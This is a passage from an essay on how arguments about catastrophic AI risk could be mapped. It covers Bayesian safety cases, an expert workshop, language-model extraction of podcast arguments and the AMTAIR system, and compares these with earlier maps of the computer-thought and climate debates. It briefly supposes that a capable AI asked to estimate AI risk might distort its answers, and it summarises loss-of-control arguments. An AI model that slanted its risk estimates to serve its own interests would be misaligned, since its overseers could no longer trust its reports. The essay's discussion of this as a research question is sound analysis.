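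Another network had one node for how often a system fails and another for how serious its failures are. Graydon and Holloway considered two hypothetical systems, one whose most frequent failures were trivial and whose disastrous failures were extremely rare, and one whose most frequent failures were disastrous. Because of the same problem of missing dependence, the network could not record which failures were frequent, so it gave both systems the same safety rating.

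A third counterexample concerns a technique that uses a different theory of evidence. The argument covers 21 hazards, with good evidence for all but one. Strong evidence about the other 20 hid the bad result, and support for the claim of safety came out at 0.765. When Graydon and Holloway merged 19 of the well-supported hazards into one, without changing the system or the evidence, support fell to 0.079. A mapper who splits one reassuring point about AI into many boxes could unintentionally inflate support in the same way.

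These examples don't show that probability theory is wrong, and Graydon and Holloway don't claim that they do. A technique might fail in a few odd cases and still be useful on average. But someone would have to show this, and most proposers had offered only an example in which the answer looked reasonable. One team had tested its method on 31 students, but it used the same data to set up the method and to assess it. Graydon and Holloway suggest three better tests:

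- Different people who apply the technique to the same argument should get similar results.
- Different but acceptable arguments about the same system should get similar results.
- Systems with higher scores should have fewer accidents.

The AI case could face the first two tests now. The last isn't available for a catastrophe that can happen only once.

Bloomfield and Rushby defend using numbers in safety arguments, but only after people have looked for objections, resolved them, and then checked that the argument is logically sound. They would reject the argument with 0.1% confidence in its hazard list before calculating anything. If they did calculate, they would multiply that 0.1% by the 90% confidence in the rest of the argument, which gives 0.09%. They blame the original result on a standard network pattern that its makers applied to every argument, and say that people should build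 each network for its own case.

They have also given up their earlier rule, which multiplied confidence at every step from the evidence to the conclusion. The rule always gave the conclusion of a large argument very low confidence, and it took little account of the argument's structure. Sometimes an argument has several subclaims because all of them must be true, and sometimes because they are different ways of checking the same thing. For example, a successful test and a separate mathematical analysis of the same software should make people more confident, not less. Their new method therefore uses a different formula for each kind of step.

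This answer works well for an engineer who can fix the system or find more evidence until no objections remain. It is harder to apply to the case for AI risk, where people disagree about nearly every premise. If mappers had to resolve the objections before calculating anything, they might never get to calculate.

### What 22 experts left open

Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. It covered cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and some ways people could lose control of AI. It compared Bayesian networks with models that follow one scenario at a time from an initial event to the resulting harm.

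The experts didn't agree on which kind of diagram suits which risk, and when two groups model the same danger differently, their results are hard to compare. Jackson and colleagues still recommend using several models. Two models might give very different estimates of the damage but the same answer about which precaution would help most, and that answer may be enough to make a decision.

It is also unclear how detailed a model should be. More nodes can represent more dependencies, but with little data they may only give a false sense of accuracy. Most models describe a single moment, although attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other. Modellers of cyberattacks can at least share a standard catalogue of the steps attackers take, but none exists for loss of control, so each group has to decide for itself what the nodes are.

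The participants considered three sources for the network's probabilities. Experts on a particular danger who also understand AI are rare, and their time is expensive. Superforecasters may do as well on some questions, but nobody knows whether they can judge, for example, how much a new model would help with one step of a cyberattack. Language models can stand in for experts cheaply, but AI systems would then be estimating the risks of AI systems, and a more capable one might have reasons to distort its answers.

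One of the scenario methods, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), uses a structured procedure in which human experts investigate and discuss each question, and each give a best guess and a range. The same people answer all the questions about a model, because thinking about one number helps with the others. But the ranges only cover uncertainty within the model. An expert who thinks an arrow is missing cannot express this by giving a wider range.

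The experts had most trouble saying how anyone would know that a model was right. Insurers can check a flood model against records of past floods, but these catastrophes haven't happened, and the point of the models is to prevent them. Jackson and colleagues suggest some partial checks. Modellers can vary each input to see how much the result changes, or test whether the most important factors stay the same when different experts supply the numbers. They can also compare single steps with experiments, such as trials that measure how much an AI model helps novice hackers. A model could pass the first two checks and still be wrong, and the experts at the workshop didn't settle what standard a model must meet to justify using it.

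## Can language models build the map from what people have said?

The map in *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* took a funded team to build, and people have kept arguing about AI risk since. A language model can read an interview or a report in minutes, so it could in principle build a map quickly and update it whenever someone says something new. Two projects have tried this on AI risk. One looks for the points where podcast guests disagree, and the other turns a written argument into a Bayesian network.

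### Premises from a podcast

Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to analyse what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI. Their 2026 revision covers interviews from April 2018 to March 2026. They treat an opinion as a chain of premises that ends in a conclusion, and they sort the premises into five types. The examples here are invented:

| Type | Example |
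|---|---|
| Factual | Several companies are trying to build superhuman AI |
| Forecast | Competition between AI companies will increase |
| Causal | Competition makes companies cut safety tests short |
| Definitional | People control an AI only if they can switch it off |
| Evaluative | Human extinction would be terrible |

Three operators link the premises. Combination joins premises that work together, implication connects premises to what follows from them, and evaluation attaches a value judgement. For example, the forecast and the causal premise in the table combine to imply that companies will cut more tests short, and an evaluation might label this as bad.

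DeepSeek and Claude do every task separately, and a third model, GPT-4.1, compares their answers with the source and decides on the final version. The models first summarize what each guest said about AI, then extract the chains from the summary. Ordinary software checks that each chain follows the format's rules.

Truong and colleagues ended up with 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects, and 76% of them rest on at least one premise that the guest never stated. The models supplied these premises by assuming the guest was trying to be coherent. Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, compared permanently safe AI to extremely complex software that has no bugs for a hundred years or more. The models added the premise that nobody has kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely.

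### Where do optimists and pessimists part ways?

To study existential risk, Truong and colleagues paired optimistic chains with pessimistic ones from other guests, which gave 9,182 pairs. The models then classified each pair by whether one person could hold both conclusions. They found that the two guests directly disagreed in 82% of the pairs and could both be right in the other 18%.

The labels "optimistic" and "pessimistic" apply to conclusions, not people. The AI researcher Sergey Levine said today's risks come more from misuse and from systems that aren't safe or reliable enough than from ones that are too capable. The models labelled this conclusion optimistic about existential risk and pessimistic about the safety of AI systems.

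For each pair of people who directly disagreed, the models looked for premises that couldn't both be true. They classified such a conflict as a root if it would remain after the two people settled their other differences. The table compares each premise type's average share of the roots with how common that type was in the two chains.

| Type | Share of roots | Share of premises |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% | 28.6% |
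| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Factual | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Evaluative | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Definitional premises make up the rest. Guests stated many facts but disagreed about comparatively few of them. Most of their roots concern how AI works or what will happen.

The number of pairs makes the evidence look larger than it is. A hundred chains on each side would be enough for 10,000 pairs, and a guest with one unusual premise would appear in a hundred of them. Truong and colleagues account for this in their margins of error, and the main pattern holds. The distinction between the two largest categories is less reliable. Their scheme defines a forecast as a prediction without a causal explanation, so a guest who explains why AI will escape control may contribute a causal premise, while one who only says that it will contributes a forecast.

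Truong and colleagues also group chains that rely on the same mechanism. This gives 38 optimistic mechanisms and 32 pessimistic ones for existential risk, a much shorter list than thousands of pairs. The most common pessimistic mechanism, a misaligned superintelligence whose goals leave no place for humans, appears in 14 chains from 12 speakers. On the optimistic side, ten speakers see no credible path to superintelligence in the near term. Grouping their chains comes close to merging ten phrasings of one objection into a single entry, although the researchers matched the two sides' mechanisms to common questions themselves.

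### LeCun and Yampolskiy

Yann LeCun and Yampolskiy make a good test because they are at opposite extremes on the chance of extinction. LeCun told Fridman that superintelligence will arrive gradually, so developers can add guardrails along the way, starting with systems about as smart as a cat. He also said that if some systems go rogue, people can use good ones against them. Yampolskiy answered in his own interview that controlling superintelligence forever is like building a perpetual motion machine, and that there is no second chance after an existential mistake.

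The models found seven conflicts between them, three of which are roots:

- Forecast: will AI improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up?
- Causal: can good AI systems stop rogue ones in time?
- Factual: does the history of people finding countermeasures to new technologies apply when the first failure may be the last?

These are much better questions than "Is AI dangerous?", and researchers could work on all three. But the premises behind them don't always conflict. For the first root, the models paired LeCun's claim that superintelligence will emerge gradually with Yampolskiy's claim that AI systems will keep improving, modify themselves and interact with malicious people, but both could be true. The third root has a similar problem, since people may have always found countermeasures in the past and still get no second chance with AI. Yampolskiy's point undercuts LeCun's inference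 from history, but the models recorded it as a disagreement about facts.

They may also have missed a root. Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can guarantee permanent safety. LeCun could agree, because he compares AI to jet engines, which engineers made safer over decades without guaranteeing that none would fail. The two may really disagree about how much safety is enough when everyone's life is at stake, which is partly a question of values.

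A root isn't necessarily a crux either. If LeCun came to expect a sudden jump in AI's abilities, the first root would disappear, along with four conflicts that the models traced to it. But he might still be optimistic, because he trusts good systems to defeat rogue ones.

### Who supplied the missing premise?

Truong and colleagues conclude that disagreement about existential risk has little to do with moral values. They anticipate the objection that people often leave their values unstated, and reply that the models recover unstated premises, including 42.5% of the evaluative ones. They add that opposing experts who spent months examining their differences also found that values weren't the main cause.

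The first answer is weaker than it looks. If a guest never mentions values, a model can make the argument coherent by adding a claim nearly everyone accepts, such as that extinction is bad. Two guests with different values could then appear to agree because the model added the same claim to both arguments.

Feng and Hunter (2026), in *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*, show how freely a language model can fill in a missing premise. An enthymeme is an argument with a premise or conclusion left out, such as "The forecast says rain, so take an umbrella". Feng and Hunter gave a model a premise and a claim, and asked for two short chains of reasoning from the premise, one leading to the claim and the other to something neutral or contradictory. They wanted both so they could test whether a logic program would pick the right one.

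The same exercise is easy to do with the AI case. Suppose the premise is that developers can't inspect a system's goals, and the claim is that the system will be dangerous. Adding "goals that nobody has inspected are usually harmful" supports the claim, while adding "training usually produces roughly the intended goals" counts against it. A model asked to make a pessimist's argument coherent will supply the first, even if the pessimist was relying on something else, such as the belief that one bad system in a thousand is too many. Another reason for caution, noted in *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (2026), is that speakers sometimes leave premises out because they would rather not have them examined. The missing premise is then the one a critic most needs, and the speaker can deny having meant it.

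People have checked only part of Truong and colleagues' results. Two doctoral students first extracted arguments from thirty of the summaries themselves, then reviewed the models' versions. They accepted 196 of the 200 chains without reservation and found nothing invented. In an earlier round in November 2025, at least one of them was only partly satisfied with 11 of 109 chains, so the extraction seems to have improved. But both rounds used the same thirty summaries, and the students saw the models' answers before judging them. It is easier to agree with a chain than to produce the same one independently.

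This check doesn't cover the comparison between guests, which produced the percentages in the table. The evidence for that comparison is that the models mostly agreed with one another. DeepSeek and Claude both found 74% of the final conflicts on existential risk, and for 60% they also located the conflict in exactly the same premises. But the models could share a mistake, as they may have with LeCun and Yampolskiy. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026), which tested models up to GPT-5.2, still calls it an open question how closely models can match people at judging the relations between claims.

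The choice of podcast also matters. Fridman's guests are influential, but one host chose them, and people explain themselves differently in conversation than in a careful article. The interviews span eight years, so a pair can contain one guest's opinion from 2018 and another's from 2026. Some apparent disagreements may be between people who knew different things about AI. The method doesn't assess whether any premise is true. Its chains represent what guests argued, so a popular mistake would appear as a mechanism with many supporters.

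### From a report to a network

The second project also tries to produce probabilities. Meyer's (2025) thesis, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, presents AMTAIR, a system that works in three main steps. A language model reads a text and extracts the claims and their causal relations. The model then adds probabilities, and ordinary software turns the result into a Bayesian network that users can explore on screen.

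The first step uses a version of the Argdown notation, and the second extends it to a format called BayesDown. A small invented example, slightly simplified, looks like this:

```
[Harm]: A new AI system causes serious harm. {"priors": {"p(true)": "0.14"}, "posteriors": {"p(true|rushed_true)": "0.30", "p(true|rushed_false)": "0.10"}}
  + [Rushed]: The developer cut its safety tests short. {"priors": {"p(true)": "0.20"}}
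```

The indented claim is a cause of the one above it. The numbers under "posteriors" are conditional probabilities, so harm is 30% likely if the developer rushed and 10% likely otherwise. The first number follows from the others, since 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.14.

A plus sign in ordinary Argdown marks a reason to believe something, but AMTAIR uses it to mark a cause. A survey in which experts predict catastrophe may be a reason to expect one, but it wouldn't cause one. A model that follows AMTAIR's instructions to look for causes may leave such evidence out or put it in the wrong place.

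Meyer ran the system on a textbook example about rain and a sprinkler, then on Carlsmith's report. The thesis chapter *AMTAIR* describes how the report's six premises became a network of 23 claims and 29 arrows, which needed more than 100 probabilities. Most of these can't be derived from Carlsmith's six percentages. The instructions for the first step tell the language model to reveal the author's reasoning, not improve it, but the instructions for the second tell it to estimate the probabilities. Most of the numbers in the network are therefore the model's own, although the diagram presents them as Carlsmith's.

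The chapter's policy example starts from one of them, a 70% chance that developers deploy a misaligned system, and calculates that mandatory safety certification could cut the risk from about 5% to about 1.2%. None of Carlsmith's six percentages is 70%. The effect of certification is also an assumption, so the example shows how someone could use the network but isn't evidence that certification would work.

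The printed extract also contains an arithmetic error. It gives permanent disempowerment a probability of 0.208 and the claim that disempowerment would be a catastrophe a probability of 0.95. Multiplying these gives a probability of catastrophe of about 20%, but the extract puts it at 5%. The 0.208 is probably the product of Carlsmith's first three premises (0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40), attached to the wrong claim. Multiplying the first five gives about 0.054 for disempowerment, and multiplying that by 0.95 gives the familiar 5%. A network can recalculate such totals from the conditional probabilities, so the error needn't affect its results. But the diagram colours each box according to the printed number, so a reader could see the wrong one. A simple automatic check would catch the error.

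### What was tested, and what was only expected?

Meyer built the extraction instructions, the software that reads the format and the interactive display. Much of the rest is only planned. In its summary of results, *AMTAIR* says that assessments "would likely reveal several patterns", and suggests that the system could be useful if it got perhaps 70–80% of the structure right. The *Discussion* chapter has a heading for adversarial testing results, but the text under it describes tests that someone should carry out. Live updates from prediction markets have not been added yet either.

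The same chapter acknowledges that the system may miss how claims relate to each other. For example, an author might write that current methods could align AI but that economic pressure makes technical solutions insufficient. The system may extract a claim about alignment and a claim about economics without recording that the second limits the first. A map of objections would then show both claims without the arrow connecting them.

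The main comparison with human work uses a 2022 paper by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen on how present-day AI might contribute to existential risk. Two people independently converted it into the same format, taking four to six hours each. According to *Bucknall Case Study*, an appendix to the thesis, they found the same main causal routes but named them differently, and their probabilities differed by 20 to 30 percentage points. Where the paper says that AI "may intensify" cyber warfare, the thesis suggests that a reasonable reader could assign it any probability from 40% to 70%. Over a chain of six such steps, that range becomes 0.4% (0.4⁶) to 12% (0.7⁶).

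This is modest evidence that two people can agree about structure, but almost no evidence about how well AMTAIR performs. The main text reports that AMTAIR processed the same paper in under two minutes, while the appendix describes this only as what the system would do. The appendix includes a manual map but no automated one to compare it with. For Carlsmith's report, the thesis reports that the automated numbers fell within the range of human readings, but gives no figures.

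The claimed saving also varies. In the abstract, the system turns weeks of work into minutes, but in the design chapter, mapping Carlsmith by hand might take days. The only human times reported are the four to six hours for the other paper. Cutting those hours to minutes would still be a large saving, but a fair comparison would include the time someone needs to check the machine's map, which the thesis recommends doing before the model adds any probabilities. AMTAIR used GPT-4 and Claude models from 2025 or earlier, and current models would probably extract arguments better, but someone would still have to run the comparison.

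### Can models supply the numbers too?

If authors rarely state enough probabilities and human readers disagree about what their words imply, one option is to have language models fill the gaps. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) directly asked 241 models in November 2026 how likely it is that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The wording came from a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question.

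| | Median | Middle 90% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 10% | 3.5% to 15.8% |
| AI researchers | 5% | 0% to 70% |

The models agree with one another far more than the researchers do, but this isn't a reason to trust them more. Kauk points out that the models' answers aren't independent judgements and probably echo the training data, including published surveys of experts. The models mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like in 18% of the explanations.

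More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. This could mean that more capable models estimate the risk more accurately, or that their developers trained them differently. Letting a model reason for longer hardly changed its best estimate but widened its range of uncertainty, mostly by raising the upper end. Nearly half of the variation among single answers was random and came from repeating the same question to the same model, so Kauk averaged five runs.

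The narrow range is a drawback for an argument map. LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about as much as two people can, and a map of their dispute should show why. If a model filled in the probabilities that neither had stated, it might give both similar, moderate numbers and hide the disagreement.

Kauk also asked for only one overall probability, whereas a network needs many conditional ones. A model that outputs 10% when prompted for the overall probability might give Carlsmith's six premises probabilities that multiply to 2% or 30%. Prompting the same model both ways would be a simple test of whether its numbers are consistent, though consistent numbers could still be wrong.

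## What happened when earlier scientific disputes were mapped?

People mapped large disputes by hand decades before language models could help. Three such projects covered whether computers can think, whether to engineer the climate, and objections to climate science. They drew or listed the arguments without calculating any probabilities.

### Seven charts on whether computers can think

In 1950 Alan Turing predicted that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". The political scientist Robert Horn wondered what people would say if Turing could return and ask whether he had been right. Horn (1998) reports in *Using Argumentation Analysis To Examine History And Status Of A Major Debate* that almost 400 scholars had joined the argument by then, in almost 300 journals and books. He wanted students and scholars to see where the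 debate stood, who had answered whom, and what to read next.

A team of four did the work. Yoshimi, a member of the team, reports in *Mapping the Structure of Debate* (2004) that between 1992 and 1997 they read over 400 articles and books and extracted 801 arguments by more than 380 authors. They sorted the arguments into 77 regions, such as whether computers can be creative or have free will, and printed them on seven charts, each three feet by four. The project grew as they read. In 1997, McBride, another member, described it as having six charts and almost 600 claims.

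Each box on the charts summarizes one argument, and arrows show which arguments support, dispute or reinterpret it. The team had eleven rules for choosing arguments. The most important were roughly these:

- Include only published arguments, not posts in newsgroups or private exchanges.
- When several authors make the same argument, use the earliest or best-known version.
- Leave out asides, nitpicking and personal attacks.
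- Leave out arguments so tentative that it is hard to tell what the author is claiming.
- Summarize technical arguments, and leave out the most forbidding ones.

Horn also included a few outrageous claims, partly for fun. The second rule is a good way to merge restatements of one objection, but the first would exclude much of the debate about AI catastrophe because it takes place on forums and podcasts. The first rule would probably exclude Bensinger's five premises and the comments under them.

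Yoshimi later tried to define exactly when one argument disputes another. The disputing argument's conclusion should contradict something in the other argument, it should be relevant, and its author should have meant it as a reply. To check relevance, a mapper turns the original claim into a question and asks whether the reply is an attempt to answer it. Suppose someone claims that a computer can think if it passes the Turing test, in which it has to convince people in conversation that it is human. A critic replies that computers can't think because they can't be creative. The question is whether a computer that passes the test can think, and the reply doesn't address that, so it belongs elsewhere on the map. Yoshimi found that most threads of relevant replies were less than five or six moves long, because people tended to drift onto another subject.

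Yoshimi holds that an argument can't dispute a later one, since the later one didn't exist when its author was writing, so the arrows of dispute never form a loop. If someone applied Phan Minh Dung's rules to such a map, no argument would be undecided, and the unanswered arguments at the ends of the threads would determine the status of all the others. Horn's team avoided this problem because they didn't calculate a verdict. They wanted readers to decide for themselves who was right, which frustrated many students. Scholars who saw the maps also asked Horn what the answer was.

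To fit everything on seven charts, the team packed the threads so tightly that, in Yoshimi's view, the debate's formal structure was largely lost. They also let each argument dispute only one other, to avoid a tangle of lines. If an argument had two targets, they could write it twice, with different wording for each. Yoshimi came to think that these were usually two slightly different arguments anyway. Under this rule, Grace's objection about the inefficiency of taking over the universe would need two boxes, because it bears on both an AI's motive and its chances of success.

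### Did the debate use the maps?

Some people found the charts useful. One graduate student told the team that the charts would have saved 500 hours of reading in the first year. Saygin (2001) wrote in *Review of Horn, R. et.al. Mapping Great Debates* that such a resource was needed because even specialists struggled to find relevant work outside their own area. The Open University's *Work on Robert Horn’s “Great Debate” Map* reports that the university had someone rebuild the maps in its own software. These are signs of interest, but they don't show that the philosophers on the charts argued any differently afterwards.

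The charts soon fell out of date. DebateGraph's post *Can computers think?* calls them a masterpiece but lists three limits: a small team had needed many years to make them, the debate had moved on, and space on paper was limited. The post appeared in November 2007, according to Open to Persuasion's copy, and announced an online version that anyone could edit, which made updates possible but still relied on people to write them.

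The first reader to comment on the post, a follower of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, objected instead that almost every box on the map was confused. The reader added that people might conceivably come across a thinking computer, just as they might come across a thinking tree. DebateGraph replied that the confusion could lie in the debate or in the map, and that open editing could correct both. But someone who thinks nearly the whole debate is confused can't easily express this by adding one more box to the map.

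### The ethics of climate engineering

Climate engineering means large-scale technical intervention to offset global warming. Some methods would reflect more sunlight away from the Earth, and others would remove carbon dioxide from the air. In 2010 the German research ministry commissioned six studies of the subject. The philosophers Gregor Betz and Sebastian Cacean wrote the one on ethics and later published an English version.

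Betz and Cacean (2012) argue in *Ethical Aspects of Climate Engineering* that in a democracy experts shouldn't choose the government's values for it. They therefore gave the ministry only conditional advice about what follows if someone holds certain values and accepts certain forecasts. They collected the literature, drew a first map, presented it at two workshops in autumn 2010, and revised it. The revised map contains 14 central theses and 106 arguments, all of which are listed in the book's appendix, *Detailed Reconstructions*. They sketched most of the arguments in a sentence or two and wrote out only some as premises and a conclusion.

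One that they wrote out is the argument that climate engineering may be the lesser evil. In plainer words, it goes like this:

1. People may one day face a situation in which nobody can give reliable probabilities, the worst that could happen without the technology is catastrophic, and the worst that could happen with it is clearly less bad.
2. In such a situation, people should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad.
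3. So people may one day be in a situation where they ought to use the technology. (From 1 and 2)
4. If they may be in such a situation, the technology should be ready, unless there are weightier moral reasons against having it ready.
5. There are no such reasons.
6. So the technology should be ready. (From 3, 4 and 5)

One objection on the map is that the technology might make even the worst effects of climate change worse, which rebuts premise 1. Others can deny premise 2 because they think extreme caution leads to bad decisions, or premise 5 because they think preparing the technology would itself be a serious wrong. People with any of these objections would reject the argument, but new evidence about side effects might change the minds of only those who deny premise 1.

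The technologies differ so much that each could have needed its own map. Betz and Cacean avoided this by using two placeholders, T for the technology and R for the kind of research. Premise 5 above is about T, so a reader replaces T with, for example, "ocean fertilization" before deciding whether the premise is true. A map of the AI case could similarly use S for the AI system. "Developers will be able to switch S off" is easy to accept if S is a chatbot, and much harder if S is a superintelligence with copies in several countries. People often discuss one kind of system and draw conclusions about the other.

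### One map, different verdicts

A reader takes a position on the map by accepting or rejecting its theses and arguments, following the rules in the chapter *Coherent Positions and their Logico-argumentative Implications*. To reject an argument, a reader only has to say which premise is false, not why. But anyone who accepts some claims must also accept what follows from them and reject any direct objection to them. The chapter works through four example positions without recommending any.

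| Position | Main reason | Something the reader must deny |
|---|---|---|
| Develop ways to brighten clouds over the sea | It is easier and more efficient than cutting emissions | That cutting emissions is preferable to climate engineering |
| Study the risks of fertilizing the ocean to absorb carbon | Knowing the risks would prevent hasty use | That the technology should be ready for use one day |
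| Don't develop sulphur particles to reflect sunlight | They would pass risks on to future generations, and the world can't give informed consent | At least one of the claims that readiness is desirable, that research has negligible side effects and that there is no better alternative |
| Develop machines that take carbon dioxide from the air | The concentration has to fall below 350 parts per million | That using the machines would be morally wrong |

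For example, people in the first row can't also make the popular claim that cutting emissions should come first. To keep both claims, they need a different reason for brightening clouds. The map leaves many other questions open to them, including whether climate engineering could be the lesser evil.

This works because the map separates the question of whether a conclusion follows from the question of whether the premises are true. But sometimes a whole dispute depends on one premise. In the argument that research would do more harm than good, seven premises list possible or probable harms, such as weaker efforts to cut emissions and large field tests. The eighth is that these harms clearly outweigh all the benefits. Betz and Cacean note that the participants in the debate hardly discuss how to weigh such side effects against each other. The map shows readers who are unsure about the eighth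 premise where the uncertainty lies, but doesn't help them resolve it.

### What the German government did with it

The map first helped the researchers themselves. Rickels, Klepper and colleagues (2011) used it to connect the work of all six teams in their combined report, *Gezielte Eingriffe in das Klima?*. Betz (2013) writes in *mapping the climate engineering controversy* that the chapters on physics, public opinion, regulation and other topics refer to the arguments that their findings affect. For instance, readers can trace an estimate of a technology's cost to the argument that climate engineering is more efficient than cutting emissions.

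In its foreword to the combined report, the ministry gives priority to cutting emissions and adapting to climate change. It says further research should improve people's ability to judge climate engineering, not prepare for its use. This position resembles the second row of the table, except that it covers all the technologies and doesn't call their use wrong.

In July 2012 the German government answered a long list of questions from the opposition Social Democrats, published with the answers in Deutscher Bundestag's *Geoengineering/Climate-Engineering* (2012). The government agreed that climate engineering has many risks and can't replace emission cuts. It hadn't decided whether the technology should play any role, and it opposed any use without enough knowledge and international rules. But it considered research necessary and was critical of moratoriums on it, as the blog post *german government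 preserves options in* (Geoengineering Politics, 2012) points out.

One exchange follows the map quite closely. The Social Democrats asked whether research on climate engineering would draw money away from cutting emissions. The map contains this worry, along with the reply that the research and emissions cuts don't exclude each other. The government said it had no plans to move money, and that different kinds of climate research don't exclude each other.

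This is weak evidence that the map influenced policy. Officials could have given the same answer without it, since both arguments were already common. The answers cite the combined report mostly for facts, such as how little the German public knew about the subject. According to the blog, the government's answers also agree with the report, but a report that leaves the choice of values to its readers is easy to agree with. Betz says such a map's effect depends on whether anyone reads the report, and he recommends talks, videos or an interactive website to involve people more actively.

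### Numbered objections to climate science

The third project began with objections instead of a whole debate. In 2007 the Australian John Cook started Skeptical Science, a website that lists common claims against the scientific account of global warming and answers each one. The list now has more than 200 entries. The first two are that the climate has changed before and that the sun is responsible. Volunteers write the answers, some at several levels of difficulty, and anyone in an online argument can link to the relevant one. A numbered list is simpler than a map because it doesn't show how the objections are related.

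John Cook, Peter Ellerton and David Kinkead (2018), in *Deconstructing climate misinformation to identify reasoning errors*, added some of the missing structure. They chose 42 common claims, wrote each one out as premises and a conclusion, and checked whether the conclusion followed. If it didn't, they looked for an unstated premise that would make the argument valid. They also checked for ambiguous words and for premises that were false. Their version of the first objection on the website's list is roughly this:

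1. The climate changed in the past through natural processes.
2. The climate is changing now.
3. So natural processes are causing the present change.

Both premises are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Adding the missing premise makes the argument valid:

1. The climate changed in the past through natural processes.
2. The climate is changing now.
3. If natural processes caused past changes in the climate, they must be causing the present one.
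4. So natural processes are causing the present change.

The added premise is false, because lightning started forest fires long before there were people, yet people start many of them today. A reader can see this without knowing anything about the atmosphere, which is one reason Cook and his colleagues recommend the method for teaching. They found a fallacy in each of the 42 claims.

Once the objections had been mapped, researchers could also count them. *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change* (Coan, Boussalis and colleagues, 2021) sorted such claims into five main groups: that warming isn't happening, that people aren't causing it, that it isn't bad, that solutions won't work, and that the science or the scientists can't be trusted. The researchers trained a language model on a large number of hand-labeled paragraphs, then applied it to about 250,000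 documents published since 1998 by contrarian blogs and conservative think tanks. These groups mainly attacked the science and scientists, and increasingly also attacked climate policy and renewable energy.

*Hierarchical machine learning models can identify stimuli of climate change misinformation on social media* (Rojas et al., 2024) adapted the method to Twitter and applied it to five million posts from 2022. More than half of the contrarian claims were attacks on people or organizations involved with the climate. Rebutting the claim that the sun is responsible for climate change would be of little use to the people who wrote those posts. In the AI debate, a similar count could show whether critics mostly deny that dangerous systems will exist or mostly distrust those who warn about them.

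### Does the method assume the answer?

The check for validity requires no assumptions about the climate. The first argument would still have a gap if scientists were wrong about carbon dioxide. The other steps rely more on already accepted conclusions. Cook and his colleagues decided which claims were misinformation before analysing them, and used established science to judge whether premises were true. They didn't test arguments for human-caused warming in the same way. Some of those would also fail, such as the argument that people must be warming the planet because this summer was hot.

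The choice of conclusion also matters. Someone who says that the climate has changed before may be trying to prove that today's warming is natural, or only that warming by itself doesn't show that people are responsible. The second argument is a reasonable undercut, but scientists can answer it with other evidence. For example, the upper atmosphere has cooled while the lower atmosphere has warmed, which greenhouse gases would cause and a brighter sun would not. Betz and Cacean tried to make every argument as strong as possible, which would require them to consider the second reading too.

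The automatic classifiers have a similar limitation, because they identify what a paragraph claims but not whether the claim is true or well supported. They may group the statement that a climate policy would raise energy prices with claims that solutions won't work, even if the statement is correct.

These assumptions do little harm for most of the claims about physical science, because decades of evidence support them. They would be harder to justify in the AI debate. A website that numbered the objections to the catastrophe case and answered them all would look like advocacy to critics, who could build their own site that numbered the advocates' arguments and answered those.

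### The cost of a map, and its maker's influence

| | Computers and thought | Climate engineering | Climate objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers | A team of four | Two philosophers, with comments from other experts | Volunteers and several research teams |
| Time | About five years | About a year | Since 2007 |
| Size | 801 arguments | 106 arguments | More than 200 claims, 42 of them written out as premises |
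| Updates | An editable version in 2007 | A lightly updated translation in 2012 | Continuing |

Horn's team mapped about 160 arguments a year. At that pace, mapping the 1,943 conclusions that Truong and colleagues' language models extracted from a single podcast would take about 12 years, though a careful team would merge many of them. A finished map also goes out of date quickly. Betz and Cacean described the debate as it stood in spring 2011, then found 44 new articles on the subject from that year alone, and called for continuous updates.

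Skeptical Science has lasted partly because people keep repeating the same claims. A 2010 answer to the claim that the sun is causing global warming needs only small changes today. Objections to the case for catastrophic AI risk can become outdated much faster. In 2021 a critic could reasonably doubt that anyone would soon build systems that make and carry out plans, but companies now sell them. After each major AI release, someone would have to check which boxes in the map were still relevant.

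All three teams of mapmakers influenced what readers could conclude, even when they tried not to. Yoshimi admits that judging relevance takes much interpretation, and that the team sometimes showed a dispute between two authors when the later one hadn't mentioned the earlier one. Betz and Cacean say there is no single correct reconstruction of a controversy. They also put the question of whether to do research at the centre of their map, so objections to using the technology appear mainly as reasons not to have it ready. A map centred on whether to use the technology would contain many of the same arguments, but readers would meet them in a different order. Their best protection against bias was to show drafts to other experts. A map of the AI case would need reviewers from both sides, because a group that agrees about the risk might not notice when it had written an opponent's argument badly.

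Horn's subject is the closest to the AI dispute, and some of the same people appear in both, including Chalmers, who is on Horn's charts and asked for the missing argument in 2023. But whether computers can think is largely a question about what thinking is, and nobody has to settle it by a deadline. The climate engineering debate is more similar in form. It concerns a powerful technology that nobody has used at full scale, with unknown side effects, and people have to decide whether to develop it before they know how dangerous it is. The main difference is that Betz and Cacean's readers disagreed mostly about what to do, whereas the AI dispute is first about what will happen. Two people with the same values can still disagree about the probability of an AI catastrophe, with one putting it at 1% and the other at 90%.

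The method of Skeptical Science suits only part of the AI dispute. A short numbered answer would be enough for objections that rest on a mistake anyone can check, such as the claim that AI systems can only chat. Another objection is that a superintelligent system would not turn against people. There is no comparable body of evidence on that question, so the answer would have to be another argument, which critics could dispute.

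## What happened when earlier disputes were argued in probabilities?

The teams that mapped the debates on thinking machines and the climate left probabilities out. In two other disputes, people assigned a probability to almost every step. Engineers were estimating how likely nuclear reactors are to melt down, and two men with $100,000 at stake were arguing about the origin of COVID-19.

### How likely is a meltdown?

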